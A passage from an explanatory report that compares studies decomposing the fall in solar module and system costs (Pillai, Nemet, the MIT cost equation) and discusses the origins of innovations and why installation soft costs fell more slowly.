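| Polysilicon use | 5.0 | 23.9% |
| Conversion efficiency | 2.1 | 10.0% |
| Unexplained | 1.5 | 7.2% |
| Total | 20.9 | 100% |

The price of silicon and the amount used account for 57 percent of the fall in cost. Efficiency matters far less than in Nemet's model because it rose by only about a fifth in these years, after more than doubling between 1975 and 2001.

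The table omits Chinese firms, although their costs were 22 percent lower than those of other firms with the same efficiency, silicon use and so on. In a 2013 engineering study that Pillai cites, Goodrich and colleagues put the cost gap between Chinese and American factories at 23 percent and attributed it to provincial subsidies and a dense regional network of suppliers. That network exists only because the local industry is large, so part of the Chinese advantage may be an economy of scale.

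Chinese firms' cost advantage could also explain the residual. Their share of the panels in the sample rose from 32 percent in 2005 to 82 percent in 2012. With that cost advantage, the shift alone would lower the output-weighted average cost by about 1.7 points a year, slightly more than the 1.5 points that Pillai leaves unexplained.

### Eight years of data

The 99 observations contain less information than they seem to, because in any given year every firm faces the same polysilicon price, industry investment and cumulative industry output. Each of these variables takes only eight values, one per year, so their effects on the eight-year decline are hard to separate from one another and from a time trend. As a result, the margin of error on the learning coefficient is wide enough to include a learning rate of about 10 percent, even with all the other variables in the regression. Pillai's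 result therefore doesn't rule out a sizable effect of industry experience.

The result for plant size is much firmer, since plant sizes differed between firms within each year. The estimate is consistent with a saving of at most about 5 percent for each doubling of plant size, whereas Nemet assumed 12 percent. Pillai suggests that both could be right because small early plants had more to gain from growing, as Nemet also argued.

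Even the variables that differ between firms are hard to separate. When Pillai compared each firm only with itself over time, efficiency and silicon use were barely significant in the same regression, but either was strongly significant without the other. Leaving out silicon use raised the estimated effect of a 1 percent gain in efficiency from 1.0 to 1.6 percent, presumably because the estimate then included some of the effect of thinner wafers.

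The estimated contributions also depend on the choice of final year. If polysilicon cost about the same in 2011 as in 2005, its price contributed almost nothing to the fall in cost up to 2011, and nearly all of its 7 points a year come from 2012. Ending in 2011 would instead increase the contribution of industry investment, which grew about tenfold between 2005 and 2011 and then fell by two thirds. With the same coefficient, investment would account for roughly 10 points a year, about twice as much as in Pillai's table. Panel manufacturing did not change enough in one year to justify such a difference.

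### Effects that are too large

A bigger difficulty is that the two leading coefficients can't be the cost shares they appear to be. In Pillai's model a panel has two purchased inputs, polysilicon and equipment, and the coefficient on an input's price should equal its share of the cost. The polysilicon coefficient is 0.91. But in Pillai and Cruz's chart the average polysilicon price never goes much above $120 a kilogram. At that price, the 7 grams used per watt in 2008 cost 84 cents, about a quarter of the $3.50 it cost to make a watt. A 1 percent fall in the polysilicon price should have cut the cost by about 0.25 percent, not 0.9 percent.

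The model also implies that price and grams should have the same coefficient, because the silicon cost is price times grams. Pillai estimates 0.91 for price and 0.52 for grams. If 0.52 were right for both, cheaper polysilicon would account for 4.0 points a year instead of 7.0, and the unexplained part would grow from 1.5 points to 4.5.

The estimate for equipment has a similar problem. Doubling the manufacturing capacity the firms together bought in a year raised their total bill by only 66 percent, making each unit of capacity 17 percent cheaper. Equipment therefore became about 0.37 percent cheaper for every 1 percent increase in spending on it. The regression associates the same 1 percent increase with a 0.26 percent fall in the cost of a panel. For cheaper equipment alone to explain that fall, equipment would have to make up 70 percent of the panel's cost. Together with polysilicon's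 91 percent, that comes to 161 percent, before counting glass, silver, aluminum or labor.

The most plausible reading is that polysilicon prices and industry investment also stand in for other changes in the same years, such as cheaper glass or better processes, and quite possibly learning-by-doing. Pillai and Cruz's regressions support this reading, because a time trend remained significant after they included silicon prices and the technical variables, and disappeared only when they added industry investment.

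### Scale at the equipment makers

Investment by the whole industry was significant, but the individual firm's investment and the industry's cumulative investment were not. Pillai infers that the saving came from the companies that sell production machinery and depended on how much the industry was buying at the time, not on accumulated experience. If machine makers have economies of scale, every panel maker benefits when the others order more. Pillai and Cruz add that a larger market gives machine makers more reason to spend on research, though neither study has data on the machine makers.

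There are two reasons to doubt that this could work quickly. The accounts spread the cost of a machine over several years, so cheaper machines in 2010 would lower reported costs only gradually. The coefficient also implies that the collapse in investment in 2012 should have raised costs by about 32 percent, other things equal. Costs instead fell by 40 percent, so the sharp drop in silicon prices that year would have to account for much of the difference.

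If the equipment effect is real, though, scale still matters, because panel makers buy machines when they expect to sell more panels. Industry investment therefore depends on demand, which in these years depended on subsidies. Pillai concludes that governments wanting cheaper panels should support technology in the polysilicon and equipment industries as well as in panel making. But if machines became cheaper because factories ordered more of them, subsidizing panel purchases would have lowered costs too.

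## The MIT cost equation: research, scale and learning from 1980 to 2012

Pillai's regression gave the price of polysilicon a weight several times as large as its share of a panel's cost. An engineering cost equation avoids this by tying each input's weight to its share of the cost. Kavlak and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote one for crystalline silicon modules and filled it in for 1980, 2001 and 2012. They divided the fall in cost, from $29.07 to $1.08 a watt in 2015 dollars, among the equation's variables. Starting in 1980 excluded the years when satellites dominated the market.

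### Three parts of a module's cost

The equation adds up what a manufacturer spends on each wafer, from raw silicon to finished module, and divides by the watts that reach a customer:

dollars per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per wafer × yield)

The three parts are

silicon = wafer area × silicon use × density × price per gram

other materials = wafer area × cost per square centimeter

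plant costs = baseline × (plant size / reference size)^(−0.27)

Silicon use is the thickness of the wafer divided by the share of silicon that is not lost as scrap. Other materials include glass, frames, metal pastes and sawing slurry. Plant costs cover labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment depreciation. Plant size is the number of modules a factory makes in a year. The baseline is what plant costs per wafer would be in a factory of the reference size, 1,000 megawatts a year.

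In 1980 a typical wafer measured 90 square centimeters and was half a millimeter thick. Four fifths of the silicon went to waste, so each wafer took about 52 grams, which cost $6.60 at $126 a kilogram. Each wafer produced 0.8 watts, but factories lost a quarter of their output to defects, which left 0.6 watts to sell. Silicon therefore cost about $11 a watt. By 2012 a wafer took 23 grams of much cheaper silicon and produced 4.1 watts, and silicon cost 14 cents a watt.

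| Part of the cost (2015 dollars per watt) | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| Plant costs | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

Kavlak and colleagues calculated only the silicon cost directly. They took a module's total cost, and the share spent on materials (69 percent in 1980, 43 percent in 2001 and 65 percent in 2012), from published estimates. They subtracted the silicon cost from the materials cost to get the cost of other materials, and counted the rest of the total as plant costs. The equation therefore reproduces the total exactly in each year, without a residual like the one in Nemet's model that could expose a mistake. Any mistake is instead included in the cost of other materials or the baseline plant cost.

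### Dividing the savings among the variables

Conversion efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001. How much this saved depends on when it happened. It would have saved $11.18 a watt if it had come first, while modules still cost $29.07 a watt, but $2.55 if it had come last, after the other changes had lowered the cost. All the variables changed together, and the data cover only the start and end points.

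Kavlak and colleagues handle this by finding a representative value for each part of the cost over the period, called the logarithmic mean:

representative cost = (cost at start − cost at end) / ln(cost at start / cost at end)

For silicon from 1980 to 2001 this is (10.88 − 0.56) / ln(10.88/0.56), or $3.48. For other materials it is $3.91, and for plant costs $4.94. A variable's saving is then the representative cost of each part it affects, multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which the variable reduced that part. Efficiency affects all three parts, so its saving is

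(3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(13/8) = 12.33 × 0.486 = $5.98 a watt

The published figure is $5.96, which differs only because of rounding, and is 24 percent of the total fall of $24.99. Wafer area affects only plant costs, because a larger wafer needs proportionally more silicon and glass but hardly more labor. The increase in wafer area saved 4.94 × ln(156/90), or about $2.70.

The savings add up exactly to the total. Each part of the cost is a product of variables, so the logarithm of its change is the sum of the logarithms of the variables' changes. Multiplying by the representative cost converts these logarithms to dollars. If the representative cost were an ordinary average of the start and end costs, the savings would not add up to the total.

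### The results for each variable

| Variable | Saving 1980–2001 ($ per watt) | Share | Saving 2001–2012 ($ per watt) | Share | Share 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion efficiency | 5.96 | 24% | 0.35 | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials | 5.51 | 22% | 0.44 | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price | 4.38 | 18% | 0.10 | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon use | 3.80 | 15% | 0.23 | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 2.71 | 11% | 0.48 | 16% | 11% |
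| Plant size | 2.07 | 8% | 1.08 | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 1.73 | 7% | 0.21 | 7% | 7% |
| Baseline plant cost | −1.18 | −5% | 0.12 | 4% | −4% |

No single variable accounts for as much as a quarter of the decline in panel costs before 2001, but plant size accounts for more than a third of the decline after 2001. Plants grew 13-fold in the first period, from 1 to about 13 megawatts a year, and 75-fold in the second, to 1,000 megawatts. Panel efficiency rose by more than 60 percent before 2001 and only 17 percent afterwards. Silicon prices contributed little to the later decline because the shortage of the mid-2000s began and ended between 2001 and 2012.

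The last column obscures much of this change because it weights each period by the dollars saved. The cost of a watt fell by $27.99 between 1980 and 2012, and $24.99 of that fall had happened by 2001, so the first period makes up 89 percent of the overall shares. But the later fall, from $4.08 to $1.08, was nearly as large in proportion, at 74 percent compared with 86 percent in the first period. If each period were weighted by its proportional fall, measured in logarithms, the overall share of plant size would be about 20 percent instead of 11.

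The data for 1980 matter most but are the thinnest. The starting cost of $29.07 is the average of two estimates, $22.13 and $36, and the $36 estimate is itself an average over modules that cost between $14 and $56. The polysilicon price of $126 is the average of $66, $150 and $162. Under the same rule, cheaper silicon would account for about 5 percent of the fall in cost before 2001 if the 1980 price were $66, and about 25 percent if it were $162, compared with the published 18 percent.

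The estimate that plant size accounts for 36 percent of the fall in cost after 2001 is uncertain too. Its exponent of 0.27 comes from a 1997 comparison between a 10-megawatt plant and a hypothetical 100-megawatt one, and is the middle of a range from 0.14 to 0.41. Across that range, plant size would account for 19 to 55 percent of the fall. The materials share for 2001 is also a 1997 figure, and at 43 percent it is far below the shares for 1980 and 2012. If the true share was 65 percent, as in 2012, plant size would account for just over a quarter of the fall after 2001.

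Kavlak and colleagues tested their results by raising and lowering most inputs by 20 percent. The results were most sensitive to efficiency, wafer area and the materials share, and in some cases non-silicon materials replaced efficiency as the largest cause of the cost decline. Efficiency is well measured, though, because laboratories test modules by a standard procedure.

### From variables to research, scale and learning

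Thinner wafers and better yield are low-level mechanisms, meaning changes in the variables of the equation. Governments and companies want to know which high-level mechanisms caused them. Kavlak and colleagues matched each variable to research, learning-by-doing or economies of scale, depending on how they judged the improvement had happened. They counted as research any change that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning-by-doing only incremental improvements from repeating routine production. Economies of scale covered bigger module plants, bulk purchases of materials and larger supplier factories.

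The MIT researchers attributed the cost changes from efficiency, silicon use and wafer area entirely to research, and those from yield to learning. They divided the savings on other materials equally between research and scale, arguing that new module designs reduced the quantity of material while bulk buying reduced its price. They attributed the effect of plant size to scale, along with changes in the price of silicon after 2001, when polysilicon makers were expanding to supply the solar industry. Before 2001, solar firms mostly used wafers that chip makers had rejected, so the researchers put the savings from cheaper silicon in those years into a category called "other", along with the baseline plant cost.

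Research accounts for 59 percent of the cost decline from 1980 to 2012, before rounding. This is the sum of 23 points for efficiency, 14 for silicon use, 11 for wafer area and half of the 21 for other materials. Scale accounts for 22 percent, from the 11 points for plant size and the other half of the materials. Learning accounts for the 7 points for yield, and the remaining 12 percent is "other". Research's share fell from about 61 percent between 1980 and 2001 to about 43 percent between 2001 and 2012, while scale's rose from about 19 percent to about 47.

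The 7 percent for learning therefore measures how much factories saved by throwing away fewer wafers, cells and modules. Kavlak and colleagues acknowledge that factory operators may also have worked out how to saw thinner wafers or grow larger crystals, which would make the share larger. In a supplementary test, they moved half the savings on wafer area and silicon use from research to learning, and all the savings on other materials to scale. In another, they left the savings on wafer area and silicon use under research and moved all the savings on other materials there too. Applying these assignments to the dollar figures gives the following shares for 1980 to 2012.

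| Mechanism | Main assignment | Highest for research | Lowest for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 59% | 70% | 35% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 12% | 33% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 7% | 20% |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Learning's share nearly triples, to 20 percent. Nemet thought learning strongly influenced yield, wafer size and silicon use. If all the savings from those three variables counted as learning, its share would rise further, to about 33 percent, the same as research.

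The tests also count efficiency gains entirely as research. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* (Gambhir, Gross and Green, 2014), a review of the technical history, describes how commercial cells lagged well behind laboratory cells until manufacturers found ways to carry out the laboratory steps faster and on a larger scale. It attributes much of that innovation to learning-by-doing in manufacturing. If that is right, some of the efficiency gains, the largest item under research, should also be credited to learning.

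On the other hand, some of the improvement in yield may not come from learning. Kavlak and colleagues attribute it partly to automation, which reduced the handling of fragile wafers, and a new factory can buy automated machines that others designed without having any experience of its own. The 7 percent attributed to learning could therefore be too high as well as too low, although most of the disputed savings would add to it. The method gives a fairly solid estimate of how much thinner wafers saved, but its division of savings among research, scale and learning is much less certain.

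Learning-by-doing accounts for an even smaller share of the cost decline in lithium-ion batteries. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, applied the same method to cylindrical cells, whose cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour of storage in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s. They attribute 54 percent of the fall to research, 30 percent to economies of scale, 2 percent to learning-by-doing and 14 percent to other causes, such as metal prices. The largest single contribution, 38 percent, came from packing more charge into a cell of the same size, and chemistry and materials science accounted for over 90 percent of the research share. Learning again includes only yield improvements, and work on pilot production lines counts as research. The batteries had already been on sale for years when the period began, so research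 remained the largest source of cost reductions long after they reached the market.

### The 60 percent credited to market policies

Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that market-stimulating policies, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60 percent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. They reason that a larger market leads companies to build bigger plants, gain experience and spend more on research. So they credited the policies with all of the economies of scale (22 percent), all of the learning (7 percent) and all privately funded research. They couldn't separate private from public research in the cost data, so they assumed an even split, which adds 29.5 points for a total of just under 60 percent. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* credits government-funded research with roughly the other 30 percent.

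The evidence for an even split is indirect. Governments paid for about half of the world's solar research in 2014 and 2015, and for about half of all renewable energy research from 2004 to 2015. In the United States, the public share of all energy research was 57 percent from 1980 to 2003. None of these figures covers solar research before 2001, when most of the fall in dollars took place. But the result doesn't depend very much on them, since

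policy share = 29 + 59 × private share of research

If the private share is 43 percent, as in the American data, the policies account for 54 percent. Using Nemet's count of laboratory efficiency records, in which companies set six of 16, their share would be 51 percent. If private research had achieved nothing, their share would be 29 percent. Changing how the variables are assigned has about as large an effect, with estimates ranging from 53 to 70 percent.

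A more questionable assumption is that the policies caused all of the scale, learning and private research. Some buyers needed no subsidy, because a solar panel was the cheapest way to power a navigation buoy or a remote telephone relay. Nemet notes that the American government made only a third of ground module purchases in 1976. If a third of the savings credited to the policies would have happened anyway, the policies' share of the cost reduction would fall from just under 60 percent to about 39. The assumption is more reasonable for the second period, when subsidies in Germany, Japan and elsewhere drove most of the growth. By the same method, the policies account for about 57 percent of the cost reduction from 1980 to 2001 and 75 percent from 2001 to 2012. Nemet, who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that growing demand was the most important driver of cost reductions over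 the preceding 15 years.

The 60 percent also can't simply be subtracted from the fall in cost to find what modules would have cost without the policies, because the rule divides up savings after the fact and the causes multiply one another. Without any gain in efficiency, for example, a watt would have cost $6.63 in 2001 instead of $4.08, a difference of $2.55, but the rule attributes $5.96 of the savings to efficiency. Simple subtraction would put the 2012 cost without the policies at about $18 a watt. Removing the policies' share of the proportional decline in each period instead gives roughly $9. Either cost would have kept solar power out of most markets, but $9 would still have been a 69 percent fall since 1980.

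### Why the three studies disagree

The table gives each factor's share of the fall in cost according to the three studies.

| Factor | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 2001–2012 | Pillai, 2005–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| Plant size | 43% | 8% | 36% | Not significant |
| Silicon price | 12% | 18% | 3% | 34% |
| Silicon use | 3% | 15% | 8% | 24% |
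| Other materials | Not included | 22% | 14% | Not included |
| Wafer size | 3% | 11% | 16% | Not included |
| Yield | 2% | 7% | 7% | Not included |
| Industry investment | Not included | Not included | Not included | 25% |
| Other or unexplained | 7% | −5% | 4% | 7% |

The studies roughly agree about efficiency. The two that cover 1980 to 2001 differ most on plant size. Nemet has the average plant growing 112-fold, from 125 kilowatts a year. Kavlak and colleagues have it growing 13-fold from 1 megawatt, although one of their sources gives 1 megawatt as the size of a large plant in 1980. If Nemet had used the smaller growth and still applied his exponent of 0.18 to the whole cost of a module, plant size would explain about 23 percent of the cost decline instead of 43. Raising the exponent to 0.27 increases that share to 34 percent. Applying the exponent only to plant costs, since a bigger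 factory uses as much glass per module as a small one, lowers it to 14 percent. The last step, to 8 percent, comes from measuring plant size in modules instead of watts. A typical module's output nearly tripled, and the equation already credits the extra watts to better efficiency and larger wafers.

Limiting the effect of scale to plant costs seems right for materials that a factory buys at a fixed price, and bulk discounts are counted under economies of scale when the variables are grouped. The plant size to use for 1980 is harder to settle. If the average plant made only 125 kilowatts that year, plant size would account for about 19 percent of the fall in cost on Kavlak and colleagues' method, more than twice the share they report.

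Kavlak and colleagues attribute 15 percent of the fall in cost to lower silicon use, and Nemet attributes 3 percent, because they differ on how much silicon a watt took around 1980. Kavlak and colleagues' figures imply about 86 grams in 1980, including the silicon in rejected modules, while Nemet has 28 grams for 1979. By 2001 their figures are close, at 16 and 18 grams. The 86-gram figure relies on a 1977 magazine article which reported that 80 percent of purified silicon became scrap, but it fits the wafer thickness and low efficiency of the time much better than Nemet's figure does.

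Kavlak and colleagues also count materials other than silicon, which Nemet left out as too cheap to matter. They estimate that savings on these materials had cut the cost of panels by $5.51 a watt by 2001, more than the fall in the price of silicon did.

Silicon price and silicon use together explain 57 percent of the fall in cost in Pillai's regression and 11 percent in the cost equation. Part of the gap comes from the choice of years, since the price of polysilicon fell by about 28 percent between 2001 and 2012 and by roughly 40 percent over Pillai's shorter period. Most of it comes from his implausibly large coefficient on the silicon price. The cost equation gives that price a weight of about 0.14, which was silicon's share of the cost of a module in both 2001 and 2012, although the share was higher during the shortage. With that weight, the price decline in Pillai's data would explain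 about 5 percent of the fall in cost, instead of the 34 percent in his regression.

Pillai's company accounts are a better guide on plant size. Kavlak and colleagues took their exponent for plant size from elsewhere rather than estimating it from the period they studied. They used 0.27, which means that doubling a plant's size cuts plant costs by 17 percent, a saving of between 6 and 10 percent of the whole cost of a module after 2001. The accounts are compatible with a saving of at most about 5 percent. One explanation is that the benefits of scale spread to all firms through cheaper machines, in which case Pillai's industry investment variable would pick them up. Another is that the 36 percent is too high.

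### Module costs since 2012

Kavlak and colleagues ended their study by illustrating how much further costs could fall. They raised efficiency and wafer area by 25 percent; cut the price and use of silicon, the cost of other materials and the baseline plant cost by 25 percent; set yield to 100 percent; and made plants ten times larger. Together these changes would lower the cost to 44 percent of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents a watt. Modules sold for 27 cents a watt by 2021 and 9 cents at the end of 2025. Efficiency rose by 55 percent, from 15.2 to 23.5 percent, and the price of polysilicon fell by about four fifths, both well beyond the scenario.

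We can see roughly where the later savings came from without a full decomposition. If a module sells for 9 cents a watt, none of its parts can cost much more than that. Other materials cost 56 cents a watt in 2012, so their cost must have fallen by at least 47 cents, about half of the total fall of 99 cents. Plant costs fell by between 29 and 38 cents, and silicon by between 5 and 14 cents. Adjusting for inflation would make the total fall slightly larger. Better efficiency contributed to all three savings, since it alone would have cut each cost by 35 percent. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 18 percent of the fall since 2012, a larger share than in the decade before.

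The starting point is probably too high, though. The 2012 cost of $1.08 is an average of five estimates, which range from 78 cents for modules made in China to $1.34 for a worldwide average, while the three price series for that year lie between 76 and 88 cents. Either manufacturers were selling at a heavy loss or the average gives too much weight to expensive factories outside China. Pillai's accounts support the second explanation, since they show a cost of 90 cents and a margin of 2 percent. Some of the apparent fall since 2012 therefore happened before then.

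Reviews of the later years list causes of the decline but do not estimate how much each contributed. *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019) credits higher efficiency, faster production lines, savings on materials and economies of scale. It traces the typical module efficiency of 19 percent in 2018 to the wide adoption of a cell design with an improved rear surface. *Roadmap on Photovoltaic Absorber Materials for Sustainable Energy Conversion* (2023) emphasizes cheaper polysilicon, thinner wafers, less sawing waste and a rise in efficiency to 21 percent. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie mainly credits economies of scale throughout the supply chain. It reports that polysilicon capacity grew more than fourfold in the 2010s while the price fell from over $80 a kilogram to $8.40. The higher price still reflected the shortage, however, and polysilicon had cost only about $36 a kilogram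 in 2001.

By the start of the 2020s, materials other than silicon made up more than half of the cost of a module, about the same share as in 2012, according to *Challenges for the future of tandem photovoltaics* (2021). The cost of glass, frames, metal pastes and other such materials must therefore have fallen about as fast as the cost of the module as a whole. These materials get less attention than cell efficiency or giant factories, but they account for about half of the decline in module cost since 2012.

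In 2025 Chinese manufacturers often sold modules close to or below cost. A study that used those prices in the cost equation would count the manufacturers' losses as technical progress, probably under other materials or the baseline plant cost, the terms that include whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain. Correctly attributing the latest part of the decline to its causes would require production costs from company accounts, like those Pillai collected for 2005 to 2012.

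## Where the innovations came from and why installation costs fell more slowly

A cost equation shows how much thinner wafers saved, but not who worked out how to cut them or whether the technique came from a solar factory. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) looked for the specific innovations behind each variable in a version of the MIT equation that covers a complete rooftop system instead of just the module.

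### Eighty-one innovations since 1970

The larger equation adds the inverter, which converts a panel's direct current into the alternating current that homes use, and the aluminum supports and wiring on the roof. It also adds the hours and wages of designers, roofers and electricians, permit fees, sales tax, and the installer's overhead and profit. Kavlak and colleagues searched journals and technical reports for each variable by name. They listed innovations that had entered commercial use since 1970 and changed at least one variable. In 2018 they asked a small number of industry experts to check the list.

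The final list has 81 innovations, about half of them in modules and half in the rest of the system. The researchers also recorded 49 other influences, such as bulk discounts, wage changes and learning-by-doing. They included learning-by-doing mainly on the assumption that repetition leads to improvement, which they acknowledge is difficult to prove with data.

To find where an innovation came from, the researchers looked for the first industry to sell it or use it widely, then followed citations back through papers and patents. If a solar patent cited an older patent for a device that did the same job in another industry, they credited that industry. The table gives some examples.

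| Innovation | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Czochralski growth | Grows one large crystal from molten silicon | Semiconductors |
| Tube diffusion | Forms the electrical junction in a wafer | Semiconductors |
| Plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition | Coats the cell so that it reflects less light | Semiconductors |
| Screen printing | Prints metal contacts on the cell | Electronics |
| Half-cut cells | Reduce electrical losses inside the module | Solar |
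| String inverters | Convert the current from a row of modules | Solar |

Semiconductor and electronics firms supplied many of the innovations, and others came from metallurgy, oil and gas, glassmaking and construction. The solar industry usually had to adapt what it borrowed. For example, makers of optical instruments already had coatings that stopped glass from reflecting light, but a coating on a solar panel has to survive years of weather. Module innovations were especially frequent in the 1970s and 1980s, while most innovations in the rest of the system came later.

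Kavlak and colleagues warn against measuring the innovations' effect on cost by counting them. Some innovations save far more than others, and the total depends on how they are divided. Czochralski growth, for example, counts as one innovation although it combines several improvements. MIT's *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (2020), an earlier report on the same project, lists 85 innovations instead of 81. The list is good evidence that solar borrowed widely, but the researchers say it can't show how much of the fall in cost came from borrowing.

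### What a better saw was worth

The wire saw is the only innovation that Kavlak and colleagues trace to a saving in dollars per watt. Factories previously used an internal diameter saw, a ring-shaped blade that slices off one wafer at a time with its inner edge. A wire saw drives a thin wire, wound many times around grooved rollers, through the whole block of silicon and cuts hundreds of wafers at once. Wire saws came from the makers of radial tires, and solar firms began using them in the 1980s.

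The calculation starts from a 1980 module at about $29 a watt and changes two variables. The wire saw uses less silicon, which saves $4.66 a watt, and it works faster, so the factory makes 30 percent more modules a year, which saves another 62 cents a watt. Together these changes cut the cost by 18 percent, to about $24. Kavlak and colleagues write in their text that the waste from sawing falls by 30 percent, but in a chart caption that total silicon use falls by 44 percent. Only the second figure fits the result, since $4.66 is 43 percent of the 1980 silicon cost of $10.88 a watt.

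That saving is larger than the $4.03 a watt that the 2018 study attributes to all reductions in silicon use between 1980 and 2012, including thinner wafers. The two figures differ because the wire saw calculation values the silicon at 1980 prices. In 2001, the extra silicon would have cost factories only about 44 cents a watt. If the saving from each innovation is calculated from the 1980 starting point, the savings could therefore add up to more than the whole fall in cost.

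The wire saw also took years to deliver its savings. Early versions cut thinner wafers more slowly, and the wafers were hard to handle in later steps, which lowered yield. Until the mid-1990s, the wire, glue and slurry cost more than the supplies for the old saws. Engineers gradually solved these problems by adjusting the wire's speed and tension, the cutting speed and the slurry's mix of abrasive powder and liquid. This could have been research at the machine makers or learning-by-doing on the factory floor, and Kavlak and colleagues don't report who did it.

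### Crystals and contacts

Czochralski growth came from the semiconductor industry. A machine dips a small seed crystal into molten silicon and slowly pulls it upward, and the silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal. Later refinements included seeds that set the crystal's orientation and optical sensors that control its diameter. A crystal with fewer defects makes a more efficient cell.

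Kavlak and colleagues don't calculate how much this saved. The calculation would be hard because, according to Nemet's figures, every module in 1979 already used single-crystal wafers. Chip makers had developed the method before the solar cost data begin, so a breakdown of costs since 1980 can include only later refinements. A borrowed technique may have been essential to the industry and still account for very little of the measured fall in cost.

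Screen printing, which the solar industry borrowed from electronics, needed a lot of adaptation. Electronics firms printed circuits by pressing metal paste through a patterned mesh. Solar firms used the process to make the electrical contacts on cells because the equipment was cheap and fast, but most of the pastes sold in the 1970s and 1980s didn't suit a silicon surface. The solar industry had to develop its own silver pastes and study how the metal bonds with the cell, because a poor contact wastes power.

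Kavlak and colleagues offer only a rough division of the savings from such innovations. They split the fall in the cost of materials other than silicon between 2010 and 2018 among groups such as metal pastes and coated glass, then divided each group's saving equally among everything that had affected it. Bulk discounts and the clustering of factories near their suppliers came out as the largest contributors, but the researchers had assumed that both affected many or all of the materials, so each received a share of nearly every saving. Kavlak and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of their method, and it isn't strong evidence about what made the materials cheaper.

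They also argue that government support for solar was critical because borrowed techniques had to be adapted, and that policies to expand the market may have been especially important. The point about market size is plausible, since a firm has little reason to develop a special silver paste for a tiny market. But the list of innovations doesn't test it, and most of the module innovations date from decades when the market was very small.

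### Soft costs and soft features

Manufacturers sell nearly identical modules worldwide, but someone still has to design each system, obtain the permits and put the modules on the roof. These soft costs now typically make up 35 to 64 percent of a system's total cost, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) examines why soft costs fell more slowly than hardware costs.

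Their main step was to separate a cost from the features that determine it. Hardware features are properties of equipment, such as conversion efficiency. Soft features are properties of a process or service, such as the time an electrician needs or the wage. A soft cost can depend on both kinds of feature. In simplified form,

installation labor per watt = (hours per module × hourly wage) / watts per module

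The hours and the wage are soft features, but the watts per module depend on the hardware.

With 1980 wafers, a 60-cell module would have produced about 48 watts, so a 5-kilowatt home system would have needed 104 modules. With 2012 wafers, a module of that size produces 246 watts, and 21 are enough. If each module takes as long to install as before, the labor for the system falls by 80 percent, even though installers are no faster. In a study that compared only hardware costs and soft costs, this saving would look like progress in installation.

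Klemun and colleagues tracked system costs from 1980 to 2017 and compared several countries. According to MIT, the project focused on American home systems because soft costs make up the largest share there. System costs fell by about 99 percent, and improvements in soft features account for only 10 to 15 percent of that fall. Klemun, quoted in HKUST's *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition* (2023), credits better hardware with nearly 80 percent of the fall in deployment costs, a fall most people would attribute to better procedures. Doubling module efficiency alone cut the cost of a system by 17 percent, and about 40 percent of that saving came through lower soft costs.

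Hardware has this advantage because it affects so many of the costs. A more efficient module lowers the cost per watt of glass, supports, wiring and labor, whereas faster permitting lowers only the cost of permits.

The 10 to 15 percent isn't an estimate of learning-by-doing, though. Klemun and colleagues count everything that happens inside a module factory as hardware, because an installer receives a finished product whose properties no longer change. A machine operator who learns to break fewer wafers therefore improves a hardware feature. Soft features include wages, which don't depend on anyone's skill at installing panels, and design work, which sped up partly because software replaced hand drawings. The project's researchers attributed shorter installation times to learning-by-doing, but this was a judgment about the likely cause, as was attributing yield to learning in the 2018 study.

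### Why installation know-how stays at home

An installer in Texas benefits from a better module made in China without learning anything new. But crews, permit offices and electricity companies hold the knowledge about installation, and they mostly stay where they are. MIT News reports that soft costs in Germany are about half those in the United States. Countries that had good soft features 20 years ago still have them, and the others have not improved much. According to HKUST, no major market in the data moved from comparatively high soft costs in 1980 to comparatively low ones in 2017.

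Jessika Trancik, the senior researcher on the study, suggests that regulation, culture and the way local firms deal with one another could explain these differences. A California city can import solar panels, but to copy German permit rules it would have to change its own laws and retrain its staff. Not every difference is worth removing. Low wages make installation cheaper, and a slower process may be safer or give customers more say.

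Few people had tried to improve these processes until recently. Most of the 81 innovations concern hardware. The soft ones, such as fast-track permits, standard templates for wiring diagrams and automated reviews of grid connections, date mainly from the 2010s, and in 2020 MIT judged that they had probably not yet affected the average system. The small contribution of soft features up to 2017 may therefore be due as much to neglect as to any limit on how far they can improve.

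Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They collected solar costs for 65 countries and found that the balance of system, meaning all costs other than the module, had fallen by about 12 percent a year, as fast as module costs. They also found that countries' costs drift toward the world average. In their model, the gap (measured in logarithms) shrinks by about 15 percent a year, so a country with twice the average cost would be 36 percent above it five years later. They interpret this as countries learning from one another.

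These findings conflict less than they seem to. The balance of system includes inverters, supports and cables, which companies trade internationally, so national costs could converge even if installation crews learned nothing from crews abroad. Gaps between countries also shrink when an unusually high figure, caused by a few expensive projects or a data error, is followed by a more typical one. Baumgärtner and Farmer's typical costs for 2023, between 30 and 90 cents a watt, look like those of large solar farms, while Klemun and colleagues concentrated on American rooftop systems. The balance of system on large solar farms may well have become cheaper as fast as the modules, and the evidence for slow progress is mostly about home systems.

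### Learning among California's installers

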